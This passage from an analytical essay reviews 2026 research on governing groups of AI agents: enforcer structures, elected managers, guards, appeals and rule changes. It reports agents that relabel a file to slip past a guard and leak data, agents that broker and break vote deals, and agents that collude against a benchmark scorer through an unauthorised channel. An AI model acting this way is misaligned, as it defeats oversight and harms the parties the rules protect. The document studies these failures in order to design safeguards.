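| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 100 / 100 / 80 | 100 / 80 / 50 | 100 / 100 / 100 |

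The table suggests that, across all six models, the choice of model matters more than the structure. Average core corruption ranges from 57 to 74 per cent between structures, but from 23 to 100 per cent between models. Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru conclude that structure matters more, except for models whose rates are already close to 100 per cent. They also suggest that capable models overwhelm the structure, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rates and is much more capable than the small Qwen models.

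Separating the branches did not reliably help either. Claude's agents committed core corruption in 6 of 10 runs with separated branches and in 1 of 10 with a concentrated executive. With so few runs, 6 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate from about 26 to 88 per cent. The structures also differed in roles, economies and number of agents (21, 23 and 28), so the experiment can't isolate the effect of concentrating power.

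The absolute rates are uncertain too. In a sample of 200 segments, human annotators agreed with 82 per cent of the judge's flags, and the judge flagged 74 per cent of the segments the annotators considered corrupt. The researchers infer that their rates are slightly too low. But a whole run counts as corrupt if one segment is flagged, and a run had roughly 150 segments. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 per cent of clean segments, about 78 per cent of clean runs would count as corrupt. The study's extra thresholds for severity and confidence reduce this problem by an unknown amount.

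### Managers, salaries and elections

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studied groups in which one member, the manager, held the enforcement power. Five agents played a public goods game for 20 rounds. The manager saw each agent's contribution, while the workers saw only the total. Each round, the manager could spend up to 10 tokens on punishments and up to 10 on rewards. Each token spent on punishment took 3 tokens from an agent, and each token spent on reward gave an agent 3. In most versions, the group elected its manager every five rounds after speeches and private messages. The researchers varied the models, the manager's pay, who could see punishments and how agents could communicate.

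The results appear to favour a strong enforcer. With no manager and no communication, Grok 3 contributed something in 16 per cent of its turns and Qwen Plus never did. With a manager, Grok always contributed, and Qwen did so in 56 to 76 per cent of its turns. Permanent managers got better results than elected ones, which did better than managers that changed every round.

However, the groups with managers could also talk. In a separate experiment without managers, communication alone raised Grok's contribution rate from 4.5 to 95 per cent and Qwen's to 62 per cent, so talking could account for most of the improvement. The baseline also varied between experiments. With neither a manager nor communication, Gemini 2.5 Flash contributed in 96 per cent of its turns in one and 55.5 per cent in another.

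When the researchers then paid the manager a salary of 5 tokens per round, more agents began to offer favours for votes in private messages. In another experiment, they made punishment anonymous, so an agent lost tokens without learning who had punished it or why.

| Model | Deal offers per 100 turns, without → with salary | Promises broken, public → anonymous punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.0 → 23.8 | 0% → 2.0% |
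| Qwen Plus | 12.0 → 26.0 | 21.4% → 21.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 → 7.2 | 4.2% → 7.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0 → 4.2 | 0% → 0% |
| Grok 3 | 0 → 1.4 | 0% → 4.3% |
| GPT-4o | 0 → 0 | 0% → 2.4% |

A salary gives agents a reason to want the job whether or not they would do it well. Agents kept only 18 per cent of the deals the researchers could trace. The differences in broken promises are small, and some may be due to chance, since there were only five trials per condition and no estimates of variation.

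Groups of agents running the same model never replaced their manager in 27 elections, and mixed groups did so in 4 of 48. Challengers split the vote, and the incumbent could vote for itself. Seyedin and colleagues see this as a failure of accountability, but voters in the mixed groups had little reason to want a change, because those groups contributed in 99 to 100 per cent of their turns. A better test would be to install a manager that punishes at random and see whether the agents vote it out.

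### What the enforcer trusts

An honest enforcer can still fail if agents can alter the records it relies on. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested this. It is the first study from the POLIS research programme and covers 5,280 episodes. In its main experiment, a planning agent at a company, Alpha, held a confidential file. A colleague at Alpha could do the work, but a specialist at another company, Beta, could do it better. Sending the file to Beta broke the rules unless the agent first got approval or used an authorised procedure to remove the sensitive parts.

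The outside specialist was always worth 10 points, and an approved transfer was worth 9. The researcher reduced the value of the internal option from 10 to 8, 5 and 2 to increase the pressure on the agent. Four models (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Mistral Small 4, GPT-4.1 Mini and DeepSeek V3.2) each faced 96 scenarios under six sets of rules. A fixed program decided whether a violation had occurred, so the results don't depend on a language-model judge.

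| Rules and enforcement | Violations in 384 episodes | Tasks completed without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 86.5% |
| Short written rule | 27 | 90.9% |
| Detailed written rule | 0 | 95.1% |
| Detailed written rule plus the file's original permission | 7 | 93.5% |
| Guard that checks the file's current label | 22 | 93.2% |
| Guard that checks the file's original permission | 0 | 95.6% |

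All 22 failures of the label-checking guard came from the 96 episodes in which agents could change the label by an ordinary step such as reformatting the file. DeepSeek caused 18 of the failures and Mistral caused four. In one failure, DeepSeek relabelled the file, which made the transfer look permissible, and then sent it to Beta. The researcher built this loophole deliberately and told the agents what the guard checked. The experiment therefore shows that some models will use such a loophole, but not how often real systems contain one.

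The detailed rule and the guard that checked the original permission both prevented every violation. With the detailed rule, no agent attempted one. With the guard, agents attempted violations in 51 episodes, and the guard blocked each attempt and let the agent choose again. Of those 51 episodes, 44 ended with the task properly completed, so blocking an action doesn't have to stop useful work.

A written rule worked much better here than in the Cournot experiment, where a prohibition on collusion made little difference. This rule named the exact act it forbade and stated that relabelling a file did not lift the restriction. The label-checking guard came without that explanation, so the study can't show whether text or code works better in general. Zero violations in 384 episodes is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 per cent. Since only the planning agent made decisions, the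 main experiment doesn't test how a group of agents would respond.

### Dividing the enforcer's power

Dividing power can make some abuses harder and others easier. Suppose each enforcing body independently has a 5 per cent chance of being corrupt. A corrupt body will punish innocent rivals and protect guilty friends whenever its vote alone is enough to do so.

| Who must agree to a sanction | Chance of corrupt punishment | Chance of corrupt protection |
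|---|---|---|
| The only enforcer | 5% | 5% |
| All three bodies | 0.01% | 14.3% |
| Any one of three bodies | 14.3% | 0.01% |
| At least two of three bodies | 0.7% | 0.7% |

Dividing rule-making, execution and adjudication among three bodies is close to requiring all three to agree. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes a system in which one branch defines the rules and the limits of each task, another does the work within those limits, and a third verifies the results before release. This prevents an agent from planning, carrying out and approving its own work. The proposal comes from a foundation, and the system would run on that foundation's own blockchain token. The paper supports the design with a worked case study but no experiment.

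The main objection, shown in the table, is that a violator can escape by capturing just one of the three bodies. A right to appeal a refusal to act would help, but every extra step takes time.

Another reason to separate functions is that they can require different standards of judgement, as Törnberg (2026) points out in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*. In scientific publishing, whether the evidence supports a claim is a different question from how much attention the claim deserves. Similarly, a monitor that also has to meet a target for fines may start to find more violations.

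Several overlapping enforcers, as in the commons that Ostrom studied, are closer to a system in which any one of three bodies can act. A violator would have to capture all of them, and each can try different rules and learn from the others. Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026), in *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’*, favour this kind of arrangement, with local experiments that people document and audit. The drawback is that a single corrupt or overzealous enforcer can punish an innocent agent. Requiring two of the three to agree makes both capture and wrongful punishment less likely than under a single enforcer, but it requires more checks.

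Even when enforcers' responsibilities formally overlap, some cases can go unhandled. Baronchelli expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. If an agent on one platform sells faulty data to a buyer on another, each platform can refer the buyer to the other. The platforms could agree in advance which of them hears such cases. They might also agree to enforce each other's bans, but a wrongful ban on one platform would then apply everywhere, which recreates the main danger of a single enforcer. Sharing the evidence and letting each platform reach its own verdict would reduce that danger.

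Enforcers can also collude. They might agree to overlook violations by each other's agents, and if one owner controls all three bodies, every figure in the table returns to 5 per cent. Keeping enforcers apart is hard. According to Törnberg, the supposedly isolated OpenAI agents that worked together against a benchmark's scorer exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel.

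### Appeals, reversible sanctions and human control

An appeal is useful only if someone other than the original enforcer decides it. Törnberg recommends recording each decision with its reasons and letting an independent body overturn it, but warns that appeals will reproduce the original bias if that body isn't actually independent.

Agents could also appeal every sanction just to delay it, but requiring a deposit that they lose if the appeal fails discourages this. Suppose the fine is 50, the deposit is 10, and the appeal body rejects 5 per cent of innocent agents' appeals and accepts 10 per cent of guilty agents' appeals. An innocent agent gains 0.95 × 50 − 0.05 × 10 = 47 on average by appealing. A guilty agent's average gain is 0.1 × 50 − 0.9 × 10 = −4, so it is better off paying the fine without appealing. Owners who can't afford the deposit would need an exemption.

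*Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* argues that sanctions should be interpretable, legitimate, proportional and reversible. A fine is easy to reverse if the controller holds the money until the appeal period ends. A suspension is only partly reversible because the agent can't recover the lost business, and deleting an agent's memory may be permanent. Where an agent could do serious harm during an appeal, a short suspension protects others and can still be mostly reversed. Making the enforcer compensate agents it wrongly suspends would also give it a reason to be careful.

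People can't review everything. On a platform with a million actions a day, a monitor that flags 67 of every 1,000 actions would produce 67,000 flags a day, and the platform would need 670 reviewers if each could handle 100 cases a day. Human review can also be too slow. Baronchelli cites the Flash Crash of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour.

Almeida and colleagues accept that machines act faster than people can oversee them, but they warn against responding with ever more layers of automated controllers, because each layer leaves less room for human decisions. They want people to set and record the agents' objectives and lead the audits. Törnberg similarly wants people to decide collective goals and acceptable risks, and lets agents choose how to pursue those goals. Under this division, software would handle routine cases, and people would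 decide serious appeals and rule changes.

### Who guards the guardians

Each of these checks adds another body that could go wrong. The Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards. If every guard needs another guard, no finite number is enough. In his economics Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) argues that the series of guards can end.

Hurwicz distinguishes the game that designers intend from the *true game*. The intended game contains only legal moves, whereas the true game also contains illegal ones, such as bribing an inspector. Players who can't gain by any legal move may still gain by an illegal one, so a Nash equilibrium of the intended game does not enforce itself. Enforcement succeeds if the legal moves remain attractive even when players consider the illegal ones. Designers of an agent society therefore have to consider what the monitors,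 controllers and operators could do, as well as what the agents they govern could do.

Hurwicz describes several ways to end the series:

- Physical devices can enforce some rules without a guard, as regimentation does in software.
- Some guardians, whom he calls *intervenors*, have ethical standards that rule out corruption and enough power to discipline others.
- Voters can remove supervisors, which gives the supervisors a reason to control the guards below them.
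- Ambition can replace virtue. In one case, members of an agency took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors. Higher officials set up a sting operation that led to arrests, which advanced their own careers.

Guards can also watch each other in a circle. The first guards a treasure and watches the third, the second watches the first, and the third watches the second. Suppose a thief would gain 50 from the treasure, and each guard would accept a bribe of 20. With only one guard, the thief would make a profit of 30. With the circle, the thief has to bribe all three guards for a total of 60, which is more than the treasure is worth. The circle fails if a guard can't detect what the guard it watches is doing, or if one trick works on all of them, which is why three copies of the same model would make a weak circle.

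Hurwicz doesn't claim that these methods always work, and gives Prohibition in the United States as an example of a law that was never effectively enforced. *Fundamental theory of institutions* (Myerson, 2009) reviews Hurwicz's theory and suggests an alternative that allows for *focal points*, outcomes that people choose because they expect others to choose them. On that view, guards may stay honest partly because they expect the other guards to be honest, and they could all turn corrupt if that expectation changed.

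For AI agents, the voters at the end of the series should probably be people. The elections run by Seyedin and colleagues give little evidence that agents would remove a bad manager, and an owner can create as many voting agents as it likes.

### Changing the rules

Whoever can change the rules can get around every other safeguard. Törnberg draws on Ostrom's distinction between three levels of rules, which could apply to a shared database as follows:

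| Level | What it governs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | Everyday conduct | No agent may make more than 30 requests an hour |
| Collective choice | How to change the everyday rules | Five of seven panel members must approve a new limit |
| Constitutional | Who has the authority to decide | Owners, customers and outside experts each appoint panel members |

Each level should be harder to change than the one above it in the table. If the panel could change its own membership by an ordinary vote, five members could replace the other two and keep control.

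Agents that vote on the rules governing them can vote together to change those rules in their own favor. Selling agents might all support a higher threshold for detecting collusion, and the buyers who would pay higher prices as a result have no vote. Giving buyers a vote would help, as would allowing one vote per owner instead of one per agent. An owner under investigation should not vote on the rule it may have broken. Having changes take effect several months after the vote also makes it harder for voters to predict who will benefit.

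An enforcer that keeps the fines has a stronger reason to look for violations, but also a reason to choose a limit that produces false alarms. With 1,000 compliant agents and a fine of 50, lowering the database limit from 30 requests an hour to 25 would make false alarms eight times as common, raising income from wrongful fines from 1,000 to 8,000 per round. Paying the fines into a fund that the enforcer doesn't control removes the incentive to cause false alarms. It also removes the incentive to look for violations, but a fixed inspection rate can replace that.

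Before changing a threshold, the panel can apply the new value to past logs and publish how many of each owner's agents it would have flagged. A change that mostly affects one competitor would then be easy to notice. But past logs can't show how agents will adapt to the new threshold. Törnberg proposes testing rules by comparing populations of agents that differ only in the rules they are subject to. He has built a journal for AI researchers, MoltJournal, where such comparisons could be run.

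Even stating a limit can change behaviour. In another POLIS experiment, four agents requested shares of 100 units of computing capacity, and the system capped every request at 30. Among agents that needed less than 30 and aimed to maximise total welfare, revealing the cap raised the number of requests for exactly 30 from 2 to 16 out of 256. Adding an instruction to request only what the task needed reduced these requests to zero. A published limit should therefore come with a statement of its purpose.

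Replacing a monitor calls for similar care. The new monitor's supplier shouldn't choose the test cases, and the operator should keep the old version ready to restore. The operator also has to protect the records the monitor reads. The POLIS guard worked because only recognised events, such as an approval, could change a file's permission. Likewise, an agent should be able to propose a change to the rules, but only an authorised decision should put it into force.

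Emergencies need a faster route than a vote that takes months. If agents discover a way to empty other agents' accounts, the rules could let an operator block the action for 48 hours, after which the block would expire unless the panel renewed it. This power should cover only temporary restrictions, so that nobody could use an emergency to cancel an investigation or grant an exemption. New penalties should apply only to later conduct.

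Human control alone doesn't make these changes fair. The people who run a platform may own shares in it or want to keep a large customer. Törnberg argues that people with authority must themselves be accountable to those their decisions affect.
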